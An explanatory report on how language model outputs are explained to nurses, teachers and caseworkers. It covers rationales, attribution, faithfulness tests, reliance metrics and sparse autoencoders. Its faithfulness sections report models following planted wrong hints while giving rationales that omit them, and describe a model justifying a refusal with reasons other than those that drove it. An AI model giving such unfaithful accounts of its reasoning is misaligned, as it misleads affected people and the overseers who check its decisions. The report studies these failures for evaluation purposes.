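# What users need from explanations of language models in healthcare, education and public policy

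## What is an explanation of a language model's output, and how can one tell whether it helps?

An explanation of a language model's output is anything that accompanies the output to help a person understand, check or contest it. That person might be a nurse reading a summary of a patient's record, a teacher reviewing a model's comment on an essay, or someone denied housing support by an official who used a model to help decide. These people are domain users, meaning that they work with the output or are affected by it. Few of them have any training in machine learning.

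Users need help because a language model's output does not come with the reasons behind it. The model estimates from the text so far how probable each possible next word is, adds a word, and repeats this until the answer is complete. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this basic task has been the same since the 1980s. Developers train a modern model on large amounts of text instead of writing rules for the task, and during training the model acquires its own strategies, which are spread over billions of computations for every word. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

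In an older sort of decision aid, the reasons for a decision are the rule itself. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined clinic that sends a patient with chest pain to a heart specialist the same day if a score reaches 2. An abnormal heart tracing adds 1, a raised level of troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) adds 1, age over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing and a blood test still pending scores 1.5 and does not qualify. If the test then shows raised troponin, the score becomes 2.5 and the patient is sent to the specialist. Anyone who can add up the points can see why. A language model contains no short list of this kind, and *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2025) points out that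 running the same model again on the same input can produce a different output.

### Seven kinds of explanation

In a hypothetical case, a family doctor asks a model whether a 74-year-old woman with reduced kidney function, who takes ramipril for her blood pressure, can take ibuprofen for knee pain. The model advises against it. What might the doctor see next to that advice?

An explanation of a language model's output is most often a rationale, which is text in which the model gives reasons for its answer. For example, a model might write that ibuprofen can reduce blood flow through the kidneys and that ramipril adds to the danger. A step-by-step rationale is called a chain of thought. Many current systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits this technique with significant recent gains in capability. Rationales are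 easy to produce and read, but they come from the same word-by-word process as the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) stress this in *From Plausible to Actionable* and argue that the model has no access to the process that generated its answer, so a rationale is unlikely to be genuine introspection.

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it moved the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute the scores. The simplest is to mask one word at a time, run the model again and record the change. Suppose the model gives "avoid ibuprofen" a probability of 0.92, which falls to 0.55 when "ramipril" is masked. The word then scores 0.37. Other methods measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word, fit a simple model that imitates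 the large one on similar inputs, or average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. The doctor would see "ramipril" and "kidney" highlighted. Sun also notes that giving each word its own score misses words that matter only jointly. Perhaps neither ramipril nor weak kidneys alone would have changed the answer. The doctor also has to guess why a highlighted word mattered.

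Source attribution links statements in the answer to documents that are supposed to support them, such as a guideline on prescribing in kidney disease. It usually uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and then writes its answer from what it finds. The doctor can read the guideline, but the search may fetch the wrong document, and Mesinovic and colleagues warn that such systems still produce false statements and unfaithful reasoning.

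A stated confidence ("90% sure") helps the doctor decide how much to rely on the advice but doesn't give the reasons for it. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If the model states 90% confidence in each of a thousand answers, about nine hundred should be correct.

The system could also show what happened to earlier patients with weak kidneys who took the same two drugs. The doctor would then judge how similar those patients are to the current one, and may be good at this. However, the system would still choose which cases the doctor sees.

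A counterfactual is a statement of what would have changed the answer, such as "With normal kidney function, a short course would have been acceptable". For the clinic's score, counterfactuals can be worked out by arithmetic. In an invented scene, Pafla and colleagues then replace the score with a chatbot, and a physician asks what would reverse its recommendation. It replies that a normal troponin and a less worrying heart tracing could do so. Asked about troponin alone, it answers that this "depends on the overall picture". Real chatbots pose the same difficulty, because such a reply is also generated text and the model may not behave as the reply describes. To get a dependable counterfactual, somebody has to change the fact in the question and run the model again, preferably several times.

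Last, researchers can trace which components inside the network were active and how they fed into the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Atakishiyev and colleagues call this mechanistic interpretability and distinguish it from local explainability, which deals with the outputs a model gives on particular tasks. Our family doctor could not read such traces, because for now that takes a specialist.

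### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

The ibuprofen case shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the doctor changes only the patient's age, from 74 to 44, and the model now repeatedly approves the drug. A 44-year-old with the same kidney function who also takes ramipril faces the same danger that the rationale described. Any doctor would find the rationale reasonable, but it left out the patient's age, which decided the answer. In a similar example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a model gives different answers about heart disease for two patients who differ only in age, so a faithful explanation should mention age. A chain of thought can also be unfaithful when every step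 is sound, because, as *State over Tokens* (2025) observes, it may set out a valid path to the answer without being the computation that the model performed.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose the model had responded mainly to the phrase "painful knee" because warnings happened to follow such phrases in its training text. An accurate report of this would seem medically absurd to the doctor, but it would be more useful than a polished paragraph about kidneys because it would show that the advice had no medical basis.

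Truth about the world is a third property, distinct from these two. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2025) rightly lists truthfulness separately. The rationale that ibuprofen endangers weak kidneys is true even if it is unfaithful because something else led the model to its advice. A doctor can use that rationale to decide about this patient, but not to decide whether to consult the model again next week, because next week's advice will depend on what the model responds to rather than on the rationale it wrote.

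Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also propose treating rationales as arguments for a person to weigh, whose value does not lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion. Although these positions seem to conflict, both look defensible depending on what the reader intends to do with the explanation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that a fluent rationale may communicate a possible reason or suggest a hypothesis, but that its plausibility is not evidence of what caused the decision.

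Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a layperson may find a diagnosis convincing because it is full of technical terms, while a doctor sees the flaw in the reasoning. They also cite studies in which people found models' rationales persuasive even though the answer was wrong. If a rationale is equally convincing for right and wrong answers, readers cannot use it to judge whether an answer is right.

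### What the explanation is for

A hospital pharmacist sees the advice against ibuprofen shortly before the prescription goes out and wants to check whether it is right. A guideline they can open is enough for this, as is a rationale whose claims they can compare with what they already know, even if neither describes how the model computed its output.

A nursing student who asks the model the same question wants to be able to answer the next one without it. For learning, the reasons must be true, apply to other patients, and be ones the student can follow. An explanation that lets the reader decide the case at a glance could be excellent for the pharmacist but poor for the student, because the student skips the thinking.

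Faithfulness starts to matter when the output is used to make a decision about somebody else. A caseworker who refuses a benefit has to justify the refusal in a letter, with reasons that the rules recognise. When asked for such reasons, a language model can write a plausible justification for a recommendation that was based on something else. An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know which fact to dispute. If the letter cites a missing payslip but the recommendation was based on the applicant's address, sending in the payslip won't help.

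An inspector who audits the system needs to know, for example, whether its advice is harsher for older patients or for people from certain districts. A single rationale cannot show this, so the inspector needs records of many cases and the means to rerun them with one fact changed. In the scheme proposed by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, regulators and auditors need log trails, counterfactuals and justifications that others can reproduce, doctors need a clear rationale, causes and an indication of uncertainty, and patients need plain words. Mesinovic and colleagues warn that what counts as explainable for a machine-learning expert may be useless to a nurse practitioner.

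### Liking, trusting, understanding, deciding

Researchers who test explanations on people measure at least four different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Preference is the easiest measure to collect. Participants say which of two versions they prefer, or rate one for clarity and usefulness. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Questionnaires measure it by asking participants how much they agree with statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy."

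Understanding is harder to pin down. One strict test is whether a person who has read the explanation can predict what the model will say about a slightly different case. Mayne and colleagues turn this into a number. Let an observer predict the model's answers without the explanation and then with it, and divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

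An observer whose accuracy rises from 70% to 79% has closed 9 of the 30 percentage points between them and perfect accuracy, a gain of 30%. The reported gains across 18 models range from 11% to 37%, but 5% to 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. The observers were other language models, so these figures show how much information the explanations carry, but not whether a nurse could extract it.

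Decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, is what patients and applicants have at stake, and trust is a poor measure of it. Reliance is behaviour: following advice or overriding it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A doctor short of time may follow a system they distrust, while another may trust the system in general but overrule it for a particular patient. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, remark that people may also think highly of a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

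A trust questionnaire can miss an explanation's effect on behaviour. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with advice from a simple text classifier. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had led to the advice. Trust barely differed, at 4.45 out of 7 without the highlights and 4.40 with them. But when participants started with a wrong answer and then received correct advice, the rate of switching was about 30% without the highlights and 39% with them.

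Accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because it does not show how people achieved it. Schoeffer and colleagues consider ten yes-or-no decisions in which the model is right seven times. A person who accepts every recommendation gets seven decisions right. A person who accepts only seven recommendations gets all ten right if those seven are the correct ones, but only four right if they include the three wrong ones. The same amount of reliance can therefore produce very different accuracy, depending on which advice people accept. If the model is usually right, an explanation can also raise accuracy merely by making people more compliant. A result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) fits this pattern. Adding explanations improved the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the effect on agreement with the advice did not differ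 measurably between correct and incorrect advice. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

### Switching and holding firm

Most researchers want explanations to produce appropriate reliance, which means that people take the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have rarely achieved this. Seeing where they fall short requires knowing what people would have decided on their own, so Schemmer and colleagues have each participant answer alone, then see the advice, then answer again. Two kinds of case are informative, and the researchers measure each separately.

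- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with the user first wrong and the model right in which the user switches to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with the user first right and the model wrong in which the user holds firm.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should both be as close to 100% as possible. Relative AI reliance below 100% means that users neglect some good advice (under-reliance), and relative self-reliance below 100% means that they sometimes follow the model when it is wrong (over-reliance, or automation bias).

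An invented example shows why one needs the pair. Doctors answer a set of questions with a model's help. In 20 cases the doctor starts out wrong and the model is right, and in 10 the doctor starts out right and the model is wrong. One group of doctors sees explanation A, and a comparable group sees explanation B.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the model's right answer, out of 20 | 15 | 12 |
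| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 60% |
| Right answers held against wrong advice, out of 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 80% |
| Right answers given up | 6 | 2 |
| Net gain in right answers | 15 − 6 = 9 | 12 − 2 = 10 |

Explanation B helps doctors more, but A is more persuasive. Doctors who see A end up with the model's answer 21 times out of 30, compared with 14 times for B. A would therefore score higher in a study that measured only agreement with the model or only how often people accept good advice.

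The margin is small and depends on the mix of cases. If the percentages stay the same but the model is right in 40 of the disputed cases and wrong in 10, A now gains 30 and loses 6, a net gain of 24, while B gains 24 and loses 2, a net gain of 22. The better the model is relative to its users, the more an explanation helps simply by being persuasive. The ranking also depends on how harmful each kind of error is, since giving up a correct diagnosis may do more harm than failing to correct a mistaken one.

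In the original 30 cases, a doctor who simply copied the model would gain 20 right answers and lose 10, the same net gain of 10 that B achieves. Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate only if person and model together do better than either would alone. B fails that test with 20 right answers, the same number as the model alone, and A fails it with 19. The highlights in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment did not pass it either.

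In practice, explanations can improve one measure of reliance while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar cases raised relative AI reliance compared with highlighted features alone, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, though both estimates had wide margins of error. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), physicians scored 64.3% and 64.6% on the two measures, and those who thought a citation supported the model's answer accepted more good advice but resisted less bad advice.

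The measures leave out every case in which user and model agree from the start, so the score does not fall when an explanation makes a user more sure of a mistake the model shares. They also require users to give a first answer without help. Schoeffer and colleagues object that in much real work the advice is already on the screen when the doctor or caseworker opens the file. Asking for a first answer may also change behaviour, because people tend to stick to what they have already said.

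Researchers have not settled on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on it and found that 16 reported accuracy, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. In 20 of the 22, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, often doing tasks where they had no expertise and nothing at stake. Nurses and caseworkers know more about their cases and have more to lose from a mistake, so the percentages from those studies may not apply to them.

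## Does a model's own account show how it reached its answer?

Nobody can tell from a rationale alone whether it is faithful. The ibuprofen rationale reads the same whether the model responded to the patient's kidneys or to her age. Researchers therefore change something, such as the patient's age, and run the model again to see whether the answer changes. Many papers skip this test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. Of the 35 that dealt with medical AI, 14 made a central claim that relied on the chain as an account of how the model reasons.

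### Testing from outside

The usual tests don't require access to a model's internals, so they also work on commercial systems. Suppose a model picks "avoid ibuprofen" from five options for the 74-year-old with knee pain, and gives a five-step rationale about her age, her kidneys, the ramipril, the danger of combining the drugs, and a safer painkiller.

To test whether a written step affects a model's answer, researchers delete the step or put an error into it, have the model continue from there, and compare the new answer with the old one. They can also delete the evidence that the rationale names, such as "takes ramipril", from the question and ask again. This shows whether the fact affects the answer, but not whether the written step does. A model could depend heavily on the ramipril in the question and not at all on the sentence it wrote about ramipril.

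In a hint test, the researcher adds a line such as "the correct answer is B" to a question where B is wrong. If the model switches to B and justifies it on medical grounds without mentioning the hint, its rationale has left out what changed the answer. A position test changes the layout instead. The researcher shuffles the options, or first shows the model a few solved examples in which the right option is always B, then checks whether the answer follows the position and whether the rationale mentions it.

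Causal density sums up the deletion tests. It is the average share of steps whose removal changes the answer:

causal density = average over all questions of (steps whose removal changes the answer ÷ steps in the rationale)

Testing the five-step rationale takes five reruns, each with one step removed. If the advice changes only when the kidney step is removed, the share of steps that affect the advice is 1/5, or 0.20. If a second question has a four-step rationale and removing any one step leaves the answer unchanged, its share is 0, and the causal density over the two questions is their average, 0.10.

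Earlier models often failed to mention cues that researchers had planted. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in the same position as the right answers in the examples. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models never mentioned the pattern in their rationales. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

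Hint tests support a firmer conclusion than deletion tests. If the hint is the only change and the answer moves to the option it names, the hint almost certainly caused the move. However, hint tests are artificial. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness about a planted hint from faithfulness in ordinary reasoning, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Still, real files contain things that work like hints, such as a referral letter that already names a diagnosis.

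### Three commercial models on medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest public versions at the time. They drew 100 questions at random from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

In the deletion test, each model listed up to five reasoning steps, each of which had to include an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with the word REDACTED and asked it again. This removed evidence from the question, although the researchers describe it as removing reasoning steps.

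| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the question intact | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct with one quotation redacted | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Causal density | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Chose B when the examples favoured B but it was wrong | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Chose the option named by a wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |
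| Physicians' rating of medical accuracy (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Laypeople's rating of ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

(The main text of the paper puts Claude's loss of accuracy at one point and the appendix at eight. Eight fits the other figures.)

Only about one redaction in ten changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues also compared how often a redaction corrected a wrong answer with how often it made a right answer wrong. For ChatGPT-5 the rates were 31% and 5%, which they interpreted as a likely, though not definite, sign of unfaithful rationales. But ChatGPT-5 had originally given only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so the redactions still lowered its accuracy overall. The 31% rate is also unreliable because it is based on only 8 questions.

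The redactions also removed less information than they seem to. One question describes a baby with silver hair and "recurrent bacterial infections". With that phrase blacked out, the model could still read in the next sentence that the baby had been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections.

In the position test, the examples barely moved the models towards B. No rationale mentioned position, but that omission is not a fault, since position had so little effect. Other models are less robust. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 38.8 percentage points when the options were shuffled.

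Results were much worse in the hint test, where a wrong hint reduced accuracy to 26% for ChatGPT-5, 20% for Claude and 13% for Gemini. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its rationales, but it followed the hint 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it. A word-matching program searched for the mentions and may have missed subtle ones. Even so, readers of the ChatGPT-5 and Gemini rationales could not have told why the answers had changed.

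For the human ratings, each of the three models answered 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a public forum for medical questions. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model wrote them. Physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness, while laypeople rated all three models favourably. Laypeople found Gemini easiest to understand, but physicians rated it least accurate. Laypeople also had more trouble following the ChatGPT-5 answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete. These ratings measure quality and plausibility but could not measure faithfulness, because the raters could not see how a model had produced its answer.

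### Why accuracy and agreement can mislead

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) used six models and 150 MedQA questions to test whether a model's reasons can be trusted when it is usually right, gives the same answer every time and agrees with other models. Each model answered and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed the mentions of one concept at a time from the question and asked again.

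In the study's worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini cites five concepts to explain its answer. Removing the facial features or the mother's substance use leaves the answer unchanged. Removing the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome or hypoparathyroidism changes it, so three of the five concepts pass the test, a score of 0.60. However, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism are the model's own conclusions and do not appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. Across all models and questions, 23.3% of the cited concepts passed.

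Right answers scored lower than wrong ones (0.212 against 0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers by a shortcut, such as recognising a familiar pattern of words, and then add plausible clinical reasons. A student who has memorised that confused elderly patients usually have delirium is using a similar shortcut, and will do well in exams until the answer depends on a heart tracing. Scores were also lower when a model repeated its answer more consistently (a correlation of −0.47), which would make sense if the model uses the same shortcut each time.

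Random variation in the models' answers could explain part of this gap. Some models often changed their answers even when the question stayed the same. OpenBioLLM, for example, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs. With such models, some answers will change after a deletion no matter what the researchers deleted, and the score counts those changes as evidence that the concept mattered. Answers probably vary more on questions the models get wrong, so the score would be higher for wrong and inconsistent answers even if the rationales were no more faithful. Rerunning the unchanged question equally often and subtracting the changes seen in those runs would show how much of the gap remains.

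Agreement between models on an answer is weak evidence for the reasoning behind it. On average, pairs of the six models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8% (shared concepts divided by all the different concepts on the two lists). MiniMax and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers, and their lists overlapped by 9.3%. A hospital that gets the same diagnosis from two models therefore hasn't confirmed the reasoning of either. The low overlap doesn't show that the models reason differently, though, because a single model's lists from repeated runs overlapped by only about 3% to 14%.

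### Scores for lessons and essays

In education, the output to explain is often a score. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of picking out the ten sentences that mattered most to a model's score for a teacher's feedback. The study used 6,005 fifteen-minute segments of transcripts from elementary mathematics lessons, and an expert had rated the feedback in each segment from 1 to 7. Large language models listed ten sentences as the most influential. For smaller models trained on the expert ratings, the researchers computed Shapley values, a form of feature attribution from game theory.

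A Shapley value is a sentence's average contribution to the score over every order in which one could add the sentences to an empty transcript. For sentence i out of n sentences:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of the other sentences, |S| is the number of sentences in S, and v(S) is the score the model gives when its input contains only the sentences in S.

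For example, a transcript might contain two sentences, "How did you get that?" and "Why does that work?" The model gives a score of 4 with neither sentence and 5 with either or both. Each sentence adds 1 point if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so each has a Shapley value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Together, the two values account for the whole rise from 4 to 5. But deleting either sentence from the full transcript leaves the score at 5, so a deletion test would give each sentence an effect of 0.

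Bueno and colleagues then deleted the chosen sentences one after another and rescored the transcript each time. For the smaller models, whose sentences were chosen by Shapley values, each deletion shifted the score by 0.005 to 0.033 points on average. For the large models, which listed their own sentences, the average shift was 0.003 to 0.039 points. Random deletions moved the score by less than 0.01 points either way. The two methods had only one or two sentences out of ten in common. Deleting the sentences chosen by Shapley values also shifted the large models' scores, but deleting the large models' choices had little effect on the smaller models' scores. The researchers conclude that Shapley values are more faithful than the models' own lists.

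The transfer between models supports them, but the rest of the comparison is less clear. The largest shift came from a language model's own list (Qwen3 235B). Each method explained a different kind of model, so the effect of the method is hard to separate from the effect of the model. In the averages, sentences that raise the score can also cancel out sentences that lower it. The bigger problem for a teacher is that the best of the smaller models missed the expert's rating by 0.96 points on average, exactly as much as a constant guess would have, so a faithful explanation of its score would mostly explain an inaccurate score.

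Human graders' explanations may not show how they reached their grades either. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) examined 400 grading traces in which ten tutors scored 100 essays on ten criteria and marked passages as evidence. The researchers built a formula to estimate how much of each grade the tutor's explanation supports, then removed parts of the explanation. The estimate fell by about 25% on average when they removed an important criterion, such as description or characters, but barely changed when they removed the marked passages. They suggest that tutors may pick passages mainly to justify a grade they have already chosen.

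That may be true of tutors, but this test can't show it. The formula gives every passage under a criterion the same value, the tutor's score for that criterion divided by the maximum, and then averages those values. If a tutor gives 3 marks out of 4 and cites three passages, each passage gets 0.75, so the average is 0.75. If one passage is deleted, the average is still 0.75, whatever the tutor was thinking.

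### When removing a step changes nothing

A step can be part of how an answer was reached even if removing it doesn't change the answer. Take the clinic's chest-pain score, which has a threshold of 2 points. Suppose the clinic adds a line worth 1 point for a previous heart attack, and a patient over 65 has an abnormal tracing, raised troponin and a previous heart attack. The total is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5. Removing any one item leaves at least 2.5, so the decision never changes and the causal density is 0. The four-line explanation is still completely faithful, because the clinic did add up those four numbers.

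Good arguments often support a conclusion in more than one way. A careful doctor looks for several signs that point to the same diagnosis, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, object that Afolabi and colleagues' test cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information in the remaining steps. Afolabi and colleagues call their figure a lower bound and recommend removing several steps at once.

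Two studies suggest that many steps in a long chain of thought are not needed for the answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that more than 90% of steps in answers to mathematics problems were dispensable when deleted one at a time. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that only about 46% of a chain could be removed together without changing the answer. The studies used different methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable. If both are roughly right, many steps are dispensable individually but not all at once.

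A high causal density wouldn't prove faithfulness either. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between two questions: whether changing the chain changes the answer, and whether the chain includes everything in the question that affected the answer. A chain can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, the model's answer might depend on every step about the kidneys but also on the patient's age, which no step mentions.

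Xu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by combining several tests. They made clinically meaningful edits to questions from four medical collections, such as changing "acute" to "chronic" or reversing a negation. Across eleven models with visible reasoning, 72.9% of the edits neither appeared in the chain nor changed the answer. When asked about preventing chronic instead of acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Redundant evidence cannot explain a chain that discusses the wrong condition. Damaging the chain also left accuracy about the same in most of the 14 models tested, and median accuracy was almost unchanged when nine models were asked to answer without a chain.

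Xu and colleagues call a reasoning chain decorative if it doesn't drive the answer. They would call it unfaithful only if it also misdescribed what did drive the answer.

### When the written steps matter more

A chain of thought should reveal more when the model depends on it to reach the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into one step of a correct chain, removed the later steps and made the model continue. For Gemma 2, a small model from Google, a changed number led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems and 64.5% on hard multi-step arithmetic. Errors in words led to wrong answers in 22.3% of cases on knowledge-based exam questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The continuations that went wrong tended to reuse the planted material, so the model was building on the error rather than just being disrupted by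 it.

The result depends on how hard the task is for the particular model. A small Llama model, for which the same tasks were harder, carried more errors through. A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning carried far fewer through and often corrected the errors. Jia and Mu tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters. Human annotators who checked a sample put the figure for the harder reasoning tasks at 24% rather than 44%, but the lower figure was still above those for the easier tasks.

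The medical results fit this pattern. Models that answer about 90% of exam questions correctly probably don't need to write out many steps, so a causal density of 0.1 is roughly what one would expect. That figure may not apply to a difficult case with a long record.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step differently. They stopped a model after every step, let it finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, a remark that there might be an error in the set-up had no effect, but a similar remark about the coordinates of one point raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Reasoning chains for hard competition problems almost always had at least one step with a substantial effect, while chains for easy problems were less likely to have one. The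 researchers also asked language models to pick out the influential steps from the text, and even the better models fell well short of what was possible. A teacher or nurse reading a chain may also have trouble identifying these steps.

As models improve, their written steps may reveal less about where their answers come from, because more of the routine questions that doctors and teachers ask will be easy for them. When Du and colleagues switched on extended reasoning in a small Qwen model, the share of responses in which the right answer was likely from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%.

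Difficulty only partly explains when a model needs its written steps, however. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* found that single steps were dispensable at every level of difficulty and that critical steps were not concentrated in the hardest problems. This may be because a model can often work out a missing step again, whereas a false step misleads it. Conflicting evidence also seems to matter. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), three models whose steps were mostly dispensable on ordinary tasks needed them in 28% to 35% of cases when the cues conflicted, as in a film review that praises the story and condemns the acting. If that holds outside such artificial tasks, a model's reasoning about a benefit claim with contradictory documents would deserve closer reading than its reasoning about a straightforward claim.

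### What an unfaithful rationale is still good for

Readers can check the statements in a rationale even when it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. For example, someone who asked about chronic mountain sickness and got a rationale about the acute form would have good reason to distrust the answer. Xu and colleagues allow for this when they describe a reasoning chain that doesn't drive the answer as potentially useful after the fact. Whether doctors catch more errors this way is a separate question, as is how teachers judge rationales for grades.

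Checking a rationale helps more with some failures than with others. Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought partly useful if it contains an error that the model silently corrected, because the answer is still right. If the model used an unstated shortcut, they consider the chain useful once someone has validated it. They call it actively misleading if a hint or bias drove the answer and the chain gives other reasons.

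A knowledgeable reader may be able to spot a flaw in a model's explanation if the answer is wrong. A physician reading ChatGPT-5's argument for a wrong diagnosis, for example, could find where it misreads the symptoms. But suppose a model recommends refusing an application because of the applicant's address, and the refusal letter cites a missing payslip. If the payslip really is missing, the applicant couldn't discover the role of the address by checking the letter.

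## Can looking inside the model help these users?

If an applicant's address led a model to recommend a refusal, it must have affected the computation inside the network. Researchers have two main ways to look for such influences. A sparse autoencoder turns the network's internal activity into a list of features with readable names. Circuit tracing follows how some of those features affect others and finally the output.

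A feature here is a pattern of activity inside the model, such as one that appears when a text is about bones. Feature attribution uses the word differently, to mean a part of the input.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each stage of its computation, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. The usual theory is that the model has more concepts than numbers, so it stores the concepts as overlapping patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to separate these patterns.

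Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, built one for medical search, the step that fetches documents in retrieval-augmented generation. It takes a list of 1,024 numbers, gives each of 3,072 possible features a score, keeps the 64 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list from the features it kept:

u = W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc

z = the 64 largest values in u, with all others set to 0

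x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the original list, u holds the scores, z holds the active features and x̂ is the rebuilt list. The network learns the weights (W) and offsets (b) during training.

Other designs let the number of active features vary, but penalise activity. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, used the simplest loss function of this kind for a model of chest X-rays. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

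L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The second term is the sum of the active features' strengths, multiplied by λ, whose value the researchers choose. Without the second term, the network could rebuild the list using a little of every feature, and individual features might not mean anything in particular.

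Suppose the original list is (2, 1). One description uses two features with strengths 2 and 1 and rebuilds the list perfectly. Another uses a single feature with strength 2.2 and rebuilds (1.76, 1.32), an error of 0.16. When λ is 0.1, the accurate description has the lower loss, 0.30 compared with 0.38. Raising λ to 0.3 gives the simpler description the lower loss, 0.82 compared with 0.90.

Training doesn't name the features, so another language model usually names each one based on texts that activate it. In Bouchacourt and Brison's study, the naming model received the five passages and five search queries that most activated a feature, plus two passages that didn't activate it, and wrote a label such as "bone" with a short description.

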